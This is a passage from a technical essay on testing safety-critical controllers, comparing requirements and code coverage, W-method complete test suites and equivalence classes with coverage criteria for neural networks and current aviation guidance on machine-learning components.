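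Suppose the programmer left out the code for the Reset switch. Tests could still execute every line of the program, and the coverage measurement would not reveal the omission because it includes only code that exists. A test of the Reset branch in the table would find the fault when injection failed to come on at low pressure.

When testers check whether code matches the model it came from, they usually judge their tests by coverage of the model. *Requirements coverage as an adequacy measure for conformance testing* suggests a related approach, which uses coverage of the requirements as well, or instead.

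How much the code measurement reveals depends on how the programmer wrote the fault. The special case for 437 could also sit inside a condition:

```
low = pressure < 900 and pressure != 437
```

Any test now executes this line, and two tests on either side of 900 make the decision both true and false. MC/DC still exposes the special case, because it requires a test in which `pressure != 437` is false and changes the result. But the programmer could instead store the answer for each of the 2,001 pressures in a list:

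```
low = stored_answer[pressure]
```

This line contains no decision, so one test at any pressure covers it completely, and none of these coverage measurements would reveal a wrong entry for 437. An engineer could still find the error by comparing the list with the requirement, since each entry belongs to one known pressure.

The aviation approach therefore needs an implementation with separate parts that only some inputs use, because otherwise coverage cannot show what the tests missed. Engineers must also be able to trace each part to a requirement, or they cannot decide whether a part the tests did not use needs another test, a new requirement or removal. Handwritten controllers usually meet both conditions, and even the stored list meets them if a tester counts its entries instead of lines of code. A neural network does not meet the second condition, because training does not tie its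 weights to table entries.

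## When passing the tests implies meeting the requirements

A suite can reach every branch, and a controller can pass the suite and still violate its requirements. Exact definitions show where the gap lies:

- Coverage: for every reachable branch, some test in the suite has a step on which its predicate is true.
- Passing: on every test in the suite, the controller's outputs equal the expected ones at every step.
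- Conformance: on every input sequence that the specification permits, of any length, the controller's outputs equal the expected ones.

If a controller passes a suite with requirement-branch coverage, the tester knows only that each reachable case arose in at least one history and that the outputs in that history were right. Conformance is a claim about infinitely many histories, so inferring it from a passed suite requires a further assumption about the controller.

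### The threshold example

Suppose the pressure can jump, and a test suite checks the exit from TooLow with two pressure readings. With no block in force, coolant injection must stay on at 14 and go off at 902. Now consider all controllers that leave TooLow when the pressure reaches some whole-number threshold θ. Such a controller passes if 15 ≤ θ ≤ 902, but only one of these 888 thresholds is correct. For example, a controller with a threshold of 15 passes, although it would turn coolant injection off at a pressure of 20.

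If the tests include pressure readings of 899 and 900, the only threshold θ that passes is 900. The gradual 89-state run from SMV comes close because it includes many pressures on the way up. If the tester can observe the mode, only about ten thresholds pass that run.

The boundary tests settle the matter only if the controller has a single threshold. Without that assumption, a controller could stay or leave at each of the 2,001 pressures independently:

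| Assumption about the controller | Possible controllers | Left after 14 and 902 | Left after 899 and 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures below 900 are right or all are wrong, and likewise from 900 up | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a single threshold | 2,002 | 888 | 1 |
| None | 2²⁰⁰¹ | 2¹⁹⁹⁹ | 2¹⁹⁹⁹ |

### The uniformity hypothesis

The assumption in the top row of the table is the one that testers make when they test one value per class. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, calls it a uniformity hypothesis. For a class D of inputs, with Φ(t) for "the program is correct on t", it reads:

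for every t₀ in D: Φ(t₀) ⇒ (Φ(t) for every t in D)

One assumption is that if one value in the class passes, all of them do. A related assumption, the regularity hypothesis, is that if the program is correct on all inputs up to a certain size, it is correct on all inputs. For a controller, the size could be the length of the input sequence.

Gaudel's theory treats a test suite and its assumptions as a pair. The pair is valid if the assumptions imply that every program that passes is correct, and unbiased if they imply that every correct program passes. Weaker assumptions generally require more tests. A tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, while one who assumes almost nothing needs an exhaustive test set, which is usually infinite. Useful suites lie between these extremes. Gaudel therefore advises against presenting a test set without its assumptions. Bernot, Gaudel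 and Marre (1991) had already added a third component, the oracle, which must be able to judge every test in the set.

In conventional code, uniformity is a reasonable assumption. A programmer who works from the mode table will probably write something like this:

```
if mode == TOO_LOW and pressure >= 900:
    mode = PERMITTED
```

The code handles every pressure with one comparison, and the likely mistakes are a wrong constant or a wrong operator. Either mistake breaks uniformity but leaves a single threshold, so tests at the boundary will find it. Engineers can also check the uniformity assumption by reading the code. *Checking Models, Proving Programs, and Testing Systems* (Gaudel, 2007) notes that they can derive uniformity hypotheses from an analysis of the program text and then prove them.

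### Errors that show up later

Uniformity over pressures isn't enough for a controller with memory. The seven input changes that reached all 12 branches of the safety injection tables ended with a rise to 1,010 and a fall to 990. Suppose a program enters High correctly but never leaves it. It keeps injection off at 990, as required, so it passes the whole suite. If the pressure then falls to 880, the program is still in High and no coolant flows.

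*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) distinguishes operation errors, where a step produces the wrong output, from transfer errors, where the output is right but the machine moves to the wrong state. Tests that take every transition of a finite-state machine once find all operation errors, but they can miss transfer errors because a test may end before the wrong state affects the output.

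Chow and, independently, Vasilevskii found a way to catch both kinds, now known as the W-method. It works on finite-state machines, so we first need the safety injection system in that form. If both switches stay off and the pressure may jump, three inputs are enough: L (a reading below 900), M (900 to 999) and H (1,000 or above). The system then has three states, and each entry gives the output and the next state:

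| State | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (start) | On, S1 | Off, S2 | Off, S1 |
| S2 | On, S1 | Off, S2 | Off, S3 |
| S3 | Off, S3 | Off, S2 | Off, S3 |

S1 is the mode TooLow, S2 is Permitted with the pressure in the middle band, and S3 is High. Jumps in pressure can also leave the system in Permitted with the pressure outside the middle band. After a jump up from TooLow, the system responds to all further readings exactly as it would in S1, and after a fall from High to below 900, exactly as it would in S3, so neither case needs its own state.

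Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the construction in terms of two sets of input sequences:

1. The state cover C reaches every state. Here it consists of the empty sequence, M, and M H.
2. The characterisation set W tells the states apart. Here it consists of L and H L. Input L turns injection on in S1 and S2 but not in S3, and H L turns it on in S1 but not in S2.
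3. Each test is a sequence from C, then at most k + 1 arbitrary inputs, then a sequence from W.

The tester assumes that the implementation has at most k more states than the specification. If this is true and the implementation passes every test, it gives the right output on all of the infinitely many input sequences. Kocsis and colleagues call a test suite with this guarantee k-complete.

When k = 0, the implementation has at most three states. The sequences in C lead it to three states that respond differently to W, so these must be all of its states. The tests then apply every input in each state and use W to identify the next state. If all the tests pass, the implementation's transition table must be the one above.

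For this machine, k = 0 gives 14 tests after we remove duplicates and tests that are the beginning of another. One of them, M H M L (for example, 920, 1,010, 990, 880), exposes the program that never leaves High.

Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, assuming no extra states. A process control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 test sequences. These tests revealed a subtle error that testing every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed.

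### The cost of extra states

A larger allowance quickly becomes expensive. For the machine above, the suite has 14 × 3ᵏ tests:

| Extra states k | States the implementation may have | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 42 |
| 2 | 5 | 126 |
| 5 | 8 | 3,402 |
| 10 | 13 | 826,686 |

Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs. With the two switches included, there are 12 input combinations, so the factor is 12 instead of 3. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the implementation, and describes the exponential factor as unavoidable.

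Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite test suite can expose every wrong implementation, because an implementation can behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and incorrectly afterwards. A tester can only aim to expose every wrong implementation in a fault domain, a set of implementations chosen in advance. For the W-method, this is the set of machines with at most n + k states, where n is the number of states in the specification.

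Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can usually justify a small k, because each Boolean variable in an implementation can double its number of states. They propose a different fault domain, in which every state of the implementation must be reachable by a sequence from the state cover followed by at most k arbitrary inputs. They prove that suites from the W-method and several of its relatives are complete for this domain too. For the three-state machine and k = 2, the same 126 tests work for implementations with up to 31 states instead of five. But an implementation that first goes wrong after a thousand steps is still outside the domain.

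### Input classes for a train speed monitor

The W-method also assumes a small set of inputs. If a tester always uses 14 for L, 920 for M and 1,010 for H, the guarantee covers only sequences of those three pressures. To extend it to all pressures, the tester needs something like the uniformity hypothesis. Wen-ling Huang and Jan Peleska worked out a version for controllers with memory. *Complete Model-Based Equivalence Class Testing for the ETCS Ceiling Speed Monitor* (Braunstein, Haxthausen and colleagues, 2014) applied it to part of the European Train Control System.

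The monitor compares a train's speed with the current limit. For limits up to 110 km/h, it warns the driver when the train exceeds the limit by more than 4 km/h, applies the service brake when the excess is above 5.5 km/h, and applies the emergency brake when it is above 7.5 km/h. For higher limits, these margins grow with the limit. A national setting determines whether the emergency brake may release as soon as the speed is back within the limit or only once the train has stopped.

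Braunstein and colleagues build the classes from the specification in two stages. They first group its states: two states belong together if every further input sequence produces the same outputs from both. This gives four groups, which correspond to normal running (including slight overspeed), warning, service braking and emergency braking. They then group the inputs: two inputs belong together if, from every group of states, they produce the same output and lead to the same group. Speed and limit are in principle real numbers, but there are only six classes:

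| Class | Early release allowed? | Tested speed and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, within the limit | No | 60, 90 |
| Within the limit, or stopped under either setting | Yes | 60, 90 |
| Above the limit, up to the warning threshold | Either | 152, 150 |
| Up to the service brake threshold | Either | 125, 120 |
| Up to the emergency brake threshold | Either | 66, 60 |
| Above the emergency brake threshold | Either | 260, 230 |

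With one input per class, the monitor becomes a machine with four states and six inputs, and the W-method supplies the tests. The proof needs the following conditions on the implementation, which together define the fault domain:

- It has the same input, output and internal variables as the specification, and the same outputs when switched off.
- It has finitely many output values and internal values.
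- Its states fall into at most m groups.
- It has a reliable reset, so that each test can begin from the initial state.
- Wherever one of its own input classes overlaps a class of the specification, the overlap contains a whole class from the partition that the tester uses.

Under these conditions, the suite is complete: every correct implementation passes, and every incorrect one fails at least one test.

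The threshold example shows how the last condition works. A controller with a threshold of 897 treats 897, 898 and 899 as high enough, whereas the specification treats them as too low. The tester's partition must have a class that lies entirely within these three pressures, so that some test is certain to use one of them. A controller with a threshold of 899 is wrong only at 899, and one with a threshold of 901 is wrong only at 900. To include every controller with a single threshold, the tester has to make 899 and 900 classes of their own, which brings back the boundary tests. Including controllers that are wrong at one arbitrary pressure, such as 437, would require a separate class for every pressure, so the method would save no tests.

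Finer classes and extra states both increase the number of tests, so a limit on tests forces a trade-off between them. Braunstein and colleagues used the six classes and allowed for two extra states. For trains with a separate service brake, this gives 756 tests once we remove those that are the beginning of another. The six classes are adequate only if the implementation uses the same conditions as the specification and has errors only in its outputs. To allow for wrong conditions, they also used a partition with 69 classes, which led to 273 tests, the number the W-method gives with no extra states. Allowing for two extra states would multiply this by 69², to about 1.3 million.

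In a small trial with three faulty versions of the monitor, both suites found all three. A suite with 100 percent requirements coverage found two, but only because its input values happened to reveal them. A suite for MC/DC found none. Braunstein and colleagues built the faults mainly as illustrations, so the trial shows that a suite with full requirements coverage can miss a fault, but not how often.

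Peleska, Huang and Hübner (2016), in *A Novel Approach to HW/SW Integration Testing of Route-Based Interlocking System Controllers*, acknowledge that engineers can rarely show convincingly that a real implementation belongs to the fault domain. They suggest picking a new random value from the class each time a test needs one. The suite remains complete for the fault domain and also finds many faults outside it, though without a guarantee. The chance of finding such a fault depends on how many inputs it affects. If the implementation uses a threshold of 897 instead of 900, it handles three of the 900 pressures below 900 incorrectly, and 100 random pressures from that band have about a 28 percent chance of including at least one of them.

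### Repeatable behaviour in a learned controller

A neural network can easily meet some of the conditions for belonging to such a fault domain. All the suites above assume that the same inputs after a reset always give the same outputs. Peleska (2013), in *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing*, says that the control decisions of each sequential component in a safety-critical system must be deterministic in any case. A network with fixed weights and no random element behaves this way. However, different hardware may round the sums differently and change a decision close to a threshold, which is a reason to test on the hardware that will run the controller. Resetting a recurrent network is also simple, since engineers only have to restore its internal state to the starting values.

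The number of output values is finite if the network's result is converted to On or Off, but not in any useful sense if the network sets a valve to an arbitrary position. Peleska's tool accepts such outputs within a tolerance, but the completeness proof for input classes requires exactly equal outputs.

### Bounded memory in a learned controller

Whether the number of states has a usable bound depends on the type of network. A feedforward network that receives only the current readings has one state. If a requirement needs no memory, unlike the safety injection system's requirements, the tester could run all 8,004 input combinations without needing a uniformity hypothesis.

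If the network also receives the last w readings, these readings are its entire memory. Any state it can reach is then at most w inputs away from the reset state, so the network satisfies Vaandrager and Melse's condition with k = w. Engineers can establish this from the design without looking at the weights. For the three pressure bands and w = 3, the suite would have 14 × 27 = 378 tests, provided the network treats all pressures in a band alike. Such a network still cannot remember a block for longer than its window, so it could not pass a complete suite for the full tables.

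A recurrent network can retain information for longer, but its memory consists of real numbers, so the mathematical model may have infinitely many states. On a computer the number is finite, but ten memory values of 32 bits each allow up to 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Many of these may behave identically, and a well-trained network might behave exactly like the three-state machine above. The tests can't establish that, because with the W-method we must assume a bound on the number of states before we can conclude anything from a pass.

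The assumption fails if, for example, a network stores a block as the number 1, multiplies it by 0.99 at every step, and treats the block as in force while the number is above 0.5. The network keeps the block for 68 steps and loses it on the 69th. A test suite that allows for two or three extra states never holds a block for more than 68 steps, so the network handles blocks correctly in every test. In handwritten code, a block is normally a Boolean variable that keeps its value until an assignment changes it, and an engineer can confirm this by finding the assignments.

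In a 2007 talk, Gaudel stated the underlying assumption for finite-state machines, which is that a transition has the same effect regardless of how the system reached its state. A recurrent network may hold different numbers in memory after starting in TooLow than after falling back into it from 920. If so, the result of a test that starts in one of these situations is weak evidence about the other.

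### Input classes of a learned controller

The condition on overlapping input classes is the hardest to justify. A network that outputs On or Off divides the inputs into classes, and on a computer there are finitely many. But training determines where those classes lie, while the tester's partition comes from the tables. If the network gives wrong outputs in a small region somewhere below 900, the partition needs a class inside that region, and the tester can't tell from the tables where to put it. Tests at 899 and 900 don't help, because a network can pass both and still be wrong elsewhere.

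A form of the same requirement appears in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026), which defines when a finite set of inputs is representative of a machine whose transitions have conditions on numbers. The definition uses a finite list of conditions that the implementation might contain, and the inputs must account for how these overlap with the conditions in the specification. For handwritten code, a tester could list the correct comparison and its likely variants, such as > for ≥ or 899 for 900, but for a network, nobody knows which conditions to list before examining the weights.

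*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) instead defines the equivalence classes by how a trained neural network, which detects obstacles on railway tracks, maps images to results. It replaces the complete suite with a statistical test based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set at least once. With 100 equally likely classes, it takes about 519 draws on average, and more if some classes are rare. The test gives a probability that a class was missed, so it doesn't prove that every class was covered. The classes also change whenever engineers retrain the network, whereas the branches of a requirement table stay the same.

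## Why the branches do not reappear inside a neural network

A tester who wants one test per class has to know where the network's own classes lie. In a ReLU network, the obvious candidates are the activation regions defined by its weights. For any input, each neuron either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero, and inputs that put every neuron in the same state form one region. Researchers have built several coverage criteria on these on-off states, much as branch coverage is built on a program's decisions.

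### Activation regions

A neuron is active if the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is zero or more. Its border is the set of inputs where this sum is exactly zero. If a neuron reads only the pressure, with weight 1 and bias −905, its border is at a pressure of 905. If it also reads the Block switch (1 for On, 0 for Off) with weight 12, it becomes active at 905 when Block is Off and at 893 when Block is On. No entry in the safety injection tables combines pressure and Block in this way.

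Inside a region, the active neurons pass on their sums unchanged and the others contribute nothing, so the network's output is a linear function of the inputs, a weighted sum plus a constant. At a border, the slope of the output may change, but its value does not jump. The network's decision therefore need not change at a border, and it can change in the middle of a region, wherever the linear function crosses zero. A requirement table, by contrast, divides its cases where the required behaviour changes.

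Two networks with the same outputs have the same error on the training examples, wherever their borders lie, so training on those examples does not favor a network with a border at 900. A network may also have many more regions than the tables have branches. With one layer of 20 neurons, each setting of the two switches allows up to 20 borders along the pressure scale, and so up to 21 regions. The four settings together allow up to 84 regions, compared with 12 branches.

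### A network with four neurons

Suppose a small network decides whether the safety injection system should leave TooLow. It reads only the current pressure p, from 0 to 999, and should leave at 900 or above. Its four neurons compute:

- A = max(0, p)
- B = max(0, p − 905)
- C = max(0, p − 910)
- D = max(0, p − 915)

The network combines them into a score and leaves TooLow if the score is positive:

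s(p) = A − 3B + 6C − 3D − 899.5

This is the same as p − 899.5 − 3h(p), where h(p) = B − 2C + D. The function h is a small bump that starts at 905, reaches 5 at 910 and returns to zero at 915. Without the bump, the network would be right at every whole-number pressure. With it, there are four regions:

| Pressure | Active neurons | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 904 | A | p − 899.5 | stay up to 899, leave from 900 |
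| 905 to 909 | A, B | 1,815.5 − 2p | leave up to 907, **stay at 908 and 909** |
| 910 to 914 | A, B, C | 4p − 3,644.5 | **stay at 910 and 911**, leave from 912 |
| 915 to 999 | A, B, C, D | p − 899.5 | leave |

The network is wrong at 908, 909, 910 and 911. If the pressure recovered to 910 and held there with no block in force, the system would keep injecting coolant.

Tests at 899, 900, 902 and 950 all pass. They include both boundary values and the pressure at which SMV's counterexample ended, and at 950 all four neurons are active. Adding 906 and 912 puts a test in every region, and those two pass as well. One test per region fails here because the regions are not uniform. The first contains correct decisions of both kinds, and the second contains three right answers and two wrong ones. (Testing both ends of every region would catch this fault, since a linear score with the same sign at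 both ends keeps it in between.)

Training could easily leave such a bump in place, because if the examples include no pressure from 908 to 911, the network's output is correct for every example.

Measuring coverage of the code that runs the network doesn't help either. The code might look like this:

```
score = -899.5
for i in range(4):
    total = pressure + bias[i]
    if total > 0:
        score = score + weight[i] * total
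leave = score > 0
```

A single test at 902 executes every line and takes both outcomes of the `if`, because neuron A is active and the other three are not. A correct network could use the same code with different weights. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that a network's control flow does not represent what it has learned.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

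Measuring how complete tests are was one of five themes that Zhang and Li found in 83 papers on neural control software from 2011 to 2018. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, puts the main proposals into a common notation. The last column applies each one to the four-neuron network, assuming its training data ranged from 0 to 980.

| Criterion | Requirement | Four-neuron network |
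|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Each neuron is active in some test | 950 alone gives 100% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Each neuron's output exceeds its maximum on the training data in some test | 990 alone gives 100% |
| Top neuron coverage | Each neuron is among the m largest in its layer in some test | With m = 1, any positive pressure gives 25%, and no suite can do better |
| Multisection neuron coverage | Each neuron's range on the training data is cut into m equal sections, and some test falls in each | Depends on m |
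| Safety coverage | Some test lies in each activation region | 900, 906, 912 and 950 give 100% |

Multisection coverage is the only one of these that can require a test that exposes the fault. The output of B ranges from 0 to 75 on the training data. With 10 sections, the first runs from 0 to 7.5, and a test at 899 covers it because B is 0 there. With 25 sections, each is 3 wide, and the second runs from 3 to 6. Only pressures from 908 to 911 give B a value in that section, so every test that covers it fails. The tester has no way to know in advance that 25 sections would expose this fault, and a narrower bump would need more. In a network with several inputs, many combinations of inputs can also put a neuron's output in the same section, and the tester learns little about the others by testing one.

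Safety coverage looks like the strongest of the five. Sun and colleagues compare it to path coverage, which requires tests to follow every possible path through a program, and they consider it impractical. Even the network with the fewest hidden neurons in their experiments on handwritten digits has layers of 67, 22 and 63. These 152 neurons could form up to 2¹⁵² on-off patterns, about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Many patterns may be impossible, but it is hard to find out which ones. Full safety coverage still misses the fault in a network with only four patterns.

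None of these criteria distinguishes the faulty network from a correct one. If the factor 3 in front of the bump becomes 2, the score is p − 899.5 − 2h(p). It falls to 0.5 at 910 but stays positive, so the network is right at every pressure from 0 to 999. The hidden neurons are the same and take the same values on every test. Any criterion based only on hidden neurons therefore gives both networks the same coverage figure for any suite, even one that contains 910, and a tester can distinguish them only by comparing their outputs with the expected ones.

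A tester could also measure how far a layer's values, taken together, are from the nearest set that occurred in training. Suppose the training data contains every pressure except 400 to 403 and 908 to 911. At 402, the nearest training example is 404, and the distance between the two sets of four values is 2. At 910, the nearest is 912, where A, B and C each differ by 2, so the distance is √12, or about 3.5. By this "surprise" measure, 910 is the less familiar input, so the tester would try it first. This result depends on the gap in the training data. If the data had included 910 and the network were still wrong there after training, the distance would be zero.

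### MC/DC for neurons

The criteria of Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can by itself change its decision. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Each requirement concerns one pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and two tests x₁ and x₂ cover it together. A neuron's sign is + if it is active and − if it is not. Since a neuron can change its sign or only its value, there are four criteria:

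- Sign-sign (SS): the condition neuron changes sign, no other neuron in its layer does, and the decision neuron changes sign.
- Value-sign (VS): the condition neuron changes value, no neuron in its layer changes sign, and the decision neuron changes sign.
- Sign-value (SV): the condition neuron changes sign, no other neuron in its layer does, and the decision neuron keeps its sign but changes value significantly.
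- Value-value (VV): the condition neuron changes value, no neuron in its layer changes sign, and the decision neuron keeps its sign but changes value significantly.

The tester chooses what counts as a significant change. A suite's coverage is the share of condition-decision pairs that two of its tests together cover. A condition or decision can also be a group of neurons, which Sun and colleagues call a feature.

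SS coverage is the closest to MC/DC, and Sun and colleagues describe it as evidence that the condition neuron's sign change independently affects the decision neuron. Their own worked example shows a weakness in that claim. It uses a layer of three neurons feeding a decision neuron with weights 2, −7 and 1:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Sum at the decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
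| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

Only the first neuron changes sign, because the second counts as active at 0 as well as at 2, so the pair formed by the first neuron and the decision neuron is covered. But the drop to −14 comes from the second neuron, whose value of 2 is multiplied by −7. If the first neuron had changed alone, the sum would have been 0, and the decision neuron would have kept its sign. In a Boolean program, holding the other conditions fixed rules out any influence from them, but neurons whose signs are fixed can still affect the decision because their values can still change.

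In the four-neuron network, each hidden neuron forms a pair with the score, whose sign is the decision. The following table uses the thresholds from Sun and colleagues' experiments, where a change is significant if the value at least doubles for SV or grows at least fivefold for VV. In the table, any change in the condition neuron counts.

| Criterion | Tests that cover the achievable pairs |
|---|---|
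| SS | B: 899 and 906. C and D: only with a test at a wrong pressure |
| VS | 899 and 900 cover all four pairs |
| SV | B: 900 and 906. C: 906 and 913. D: 912 and 950 |
| VV | 900 and 902 cover all four pairs |

Neuron A never changes sign in this range, so its SS and SV pairs are impossible. A suite can satisfy VS, SV and VV without exercising the fault.

SS coverage does find the fault. To cover the pair for C, a tester needs one pressure from 905 to 909 and one from 910 to 914 with opposite decisions. The correct decision at all of these pressures is to leave, so one of the two tests must fail. The same reasoning applies to D. In the corrected network, with factor 2, the pairs for C and D are impossible. The six earlier tests cover only the pair for B in either network, so the tester has to search for the missing pairs to learn which network it is. A complete search returns a pressure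 that gives the wrong decision if the network is faulty, and proves that the missing pairs do not exist if it is the corrected one. A model checker does the same when it proves that a branch is infeasible.

(Sun and colleagues rank safety coverage above SS coverage. That holds for pairs of hidden neurons, but an activation region does not fix the sign of the score, which is why visiting all four regions leaves two SS pairs open.)

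The success of SS coverage depends on how the network is built. Suppose we replace C with two identical neurons, each with an output weight of 3, and D with two identical neurons, each with −1.5. The score stays the same at every pressure, including those where it is wrong. But each neuron now always changes sign with its twin, so the SS pairs for all four twins, which require one neuron to change alone, are impossible. Only the pair for B remains. Tests at 899 and 906 cover it, so the tester can report full coverage of the achievable pairs with the fault still there. Treating each set of twins as one feature would restore the missing requirements, if the tester knew about the twins. Ordinary MC/DC depends on program structure in a similar way, but a programmer chooses that structure and can explain it, whereas these weights came from training.

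### What the experiments measured

Sun and colleagues generate tests by taking an existing input and fixing the on-off states of the relevant neurons, except those the criterion requires to change. The network is then linear, so a linear programming solver can find the closest second input that covers the pair. For networks too large for this method, they follow the gradient of the network's output instead, which scales to millions of neurons but may miss pairs that exist.

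They trained ten networks, each to at least 97 percent accuracy, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They then used the solver to generate tests for every criterion and measured the share of test pairs that were adversarial examples, meaning two very close inputs that the network labels differently.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
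| SS | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| VS | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| SV | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| VV | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

Pairs in deeper layers were harder to cover, and the middle layers seemed to produce most of the adversarial examples. Restricting SS coverage to the ten largest weights into each neuron gave comparable results with fewer tests. Sun and colleagues used the gradient method on a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and reached more than 90 percent SS coverage. On average, 84.36 percent of the generated tests were adversarial.

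The experiments show that a tool can reach high coverage and that the resulting tests include failures, but they are weaker evidence that coverage finds the failures. The solver looks for the closest possible second input, and adversarial examples are by definition close to another input, so the search favours them whichever pair it is covering. The gradient method starts from a known technique for producing adversarial examples. The jump from at most 18.9 percent on MNIST to 84 percent on CIFAR-10 could come from the method, the network or the images as easily as from the criterion. The MNIST experiment also doesn't compare its tests with a suite of equal size generated without regard to coverage. For ordinary programs, that comparison showed that some suites with full coverage found fewer faults than random ones.

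Sun and colleagues report that a few of the non-adversarial tests in their MNIST experiment are enough to reach high neuron coverage. A test suite can therefore reach high neuron coverage without any test failing, even though the same network fails on other generated tests.

Adversarial examples are also a poor substitute for faults in a controller. Sun and colleagues use them because having people label every generated image would cost too much. Their test passes if the network gives an image the same label as some nearby image whose correct label is known. In deciding whether to leave TooLow, a network should treat pressures of 899 and 900 differently, but this oracle would report a failure because no two readings are closer. The tables supply the correct output for every pressure, so a study of learned controllers could count real violations. It could add bumps like the one at 910 to otherwise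 correct networks and compare test suites of the same size, as researchers did with faulty flight guidance specifications.

### What aviation guidance asks for instead

Aviation software standards combine tests based on requirements with a measurement of the code those tests execute, which works if engineers can trace the code back to requirements. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, explains that machine learning produces the low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to the functions the system needs.

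The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detail. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which EASA dates to March 2024, lists objectives for a company that seeks approval. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it excludes networks that go on learning in operation. In place of structural coverage of the network, EASA asks for several kinds of evidence:

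| Objective | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| LM-10 | Tests based on the requirements, with an analysis confirming that the tests cover all of them |
| LM-12 | Stable outputs under small input changes such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | A bound on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development, checked on test data |
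| LM-16 | Completeness of all this, including an evaluation that covers all pairs of domain parameters |
| IMP-05 | Ordinary software and hardware assurance for the item that runs the network |

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the four-neuron network, it is every pressure from 0 to 999. No objective in the table requires neuron coverage or its variants. Code coverage is still relevant under IMP-05, but there it checks the loop that multiplies and adds, which the faulty network runs correctly.

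LM-12 is more likely than LM-10 to expose the fault at 910. The six earlier tests could satisfy LM-10, since they cover both the decision to stay and the decision to leave. Under LM-12, a tester who varies the reading at 912 by one in each direction reaches 911, where the network wrongly stays in TooLow. The same check at 900 reaches 899, where the decision is supposed to change, so the tester still needs the requirement to interpret the result. EASA asks for stability tests throughout the domain, including edge and corner cases, but the fault lies at neither a threshold nor the end of the range. Whether a test comes close enough to it depends on how densely the tester samples.

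Covering pairs of parameters is less demanding. If the domain of the full safety injection system consists of three pressure bands and two switches, six tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Pressure | Block | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 900 | On | On |
| 2 | below 900 | Off | Off |
| 3 | 900 to 999 | On | Off |
| 4 | 900 to 999 | Off | On |
| 5 | 1,000 or above | On | On |
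| 6 | 1,000 or above | Off | Off |

This finds faults that depend on a combination of two parameters, such as a block that fails only at high pressure. It does not specify which pressure to use within a band, so 920 would satisfy tests 3 and 4.

The bounds in LM-04 come from statistical learning theory. They have the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where G is the gap between the error rate in development and in operation, ε is the largest gap the company is willing to accept, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. One version that EASA gives is

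G < √((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. A controller with a single adjustable threshold has d = 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is below 3.8 percentage points. For a family of networks with d = 10,000, a million examples only bring it below 23 points. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, and suggests that companies could instead obtain a bound from a large separate test set.

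Even a tight bound concerns the average over all inputs. If every pressure from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the four-neuron network's error rate is 0.4 percent, so a guarantee of an error rate below 1 percent would not rule out the fault. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee openly accepts this kind of evidence. It describes the draft as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error.

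The draft limits the consequences by restricting its first issue to networks trained before deployment by supervised learning, at development assurance level C or below. Levels A and B are for more serious failures, and DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A, so the draft excludes the level that would most need a substitute for MC/DC. A controller trained by reinforcement learning would also have to wait for a later issue.

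All of this guidance was still unfinished in autumn 2026. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning with a target date of June 2027.

EASA's concept paper is not binding, and the agency describes the paper's second issue as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent during operation. EASA has separately proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the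 Cockpit* on 10 September that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

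## Requirements-based tests applied to learned components

EASA expects a company to test a learned component against its requirements and to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. If the requirements are SCR tables, a tester can generate a branch suite and use the tables as the oracle. However, a complete set of SCR tables fixes the output for every input sequence, so a computer could run the tables as the controller. Engineers might still train a network to imitate a controller that is too slow or uses too much energy. In many other cases, they train a network because nobody can write down the full behaviour, so they can't write complete tables either.

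### Requirements that leave some behaviour open

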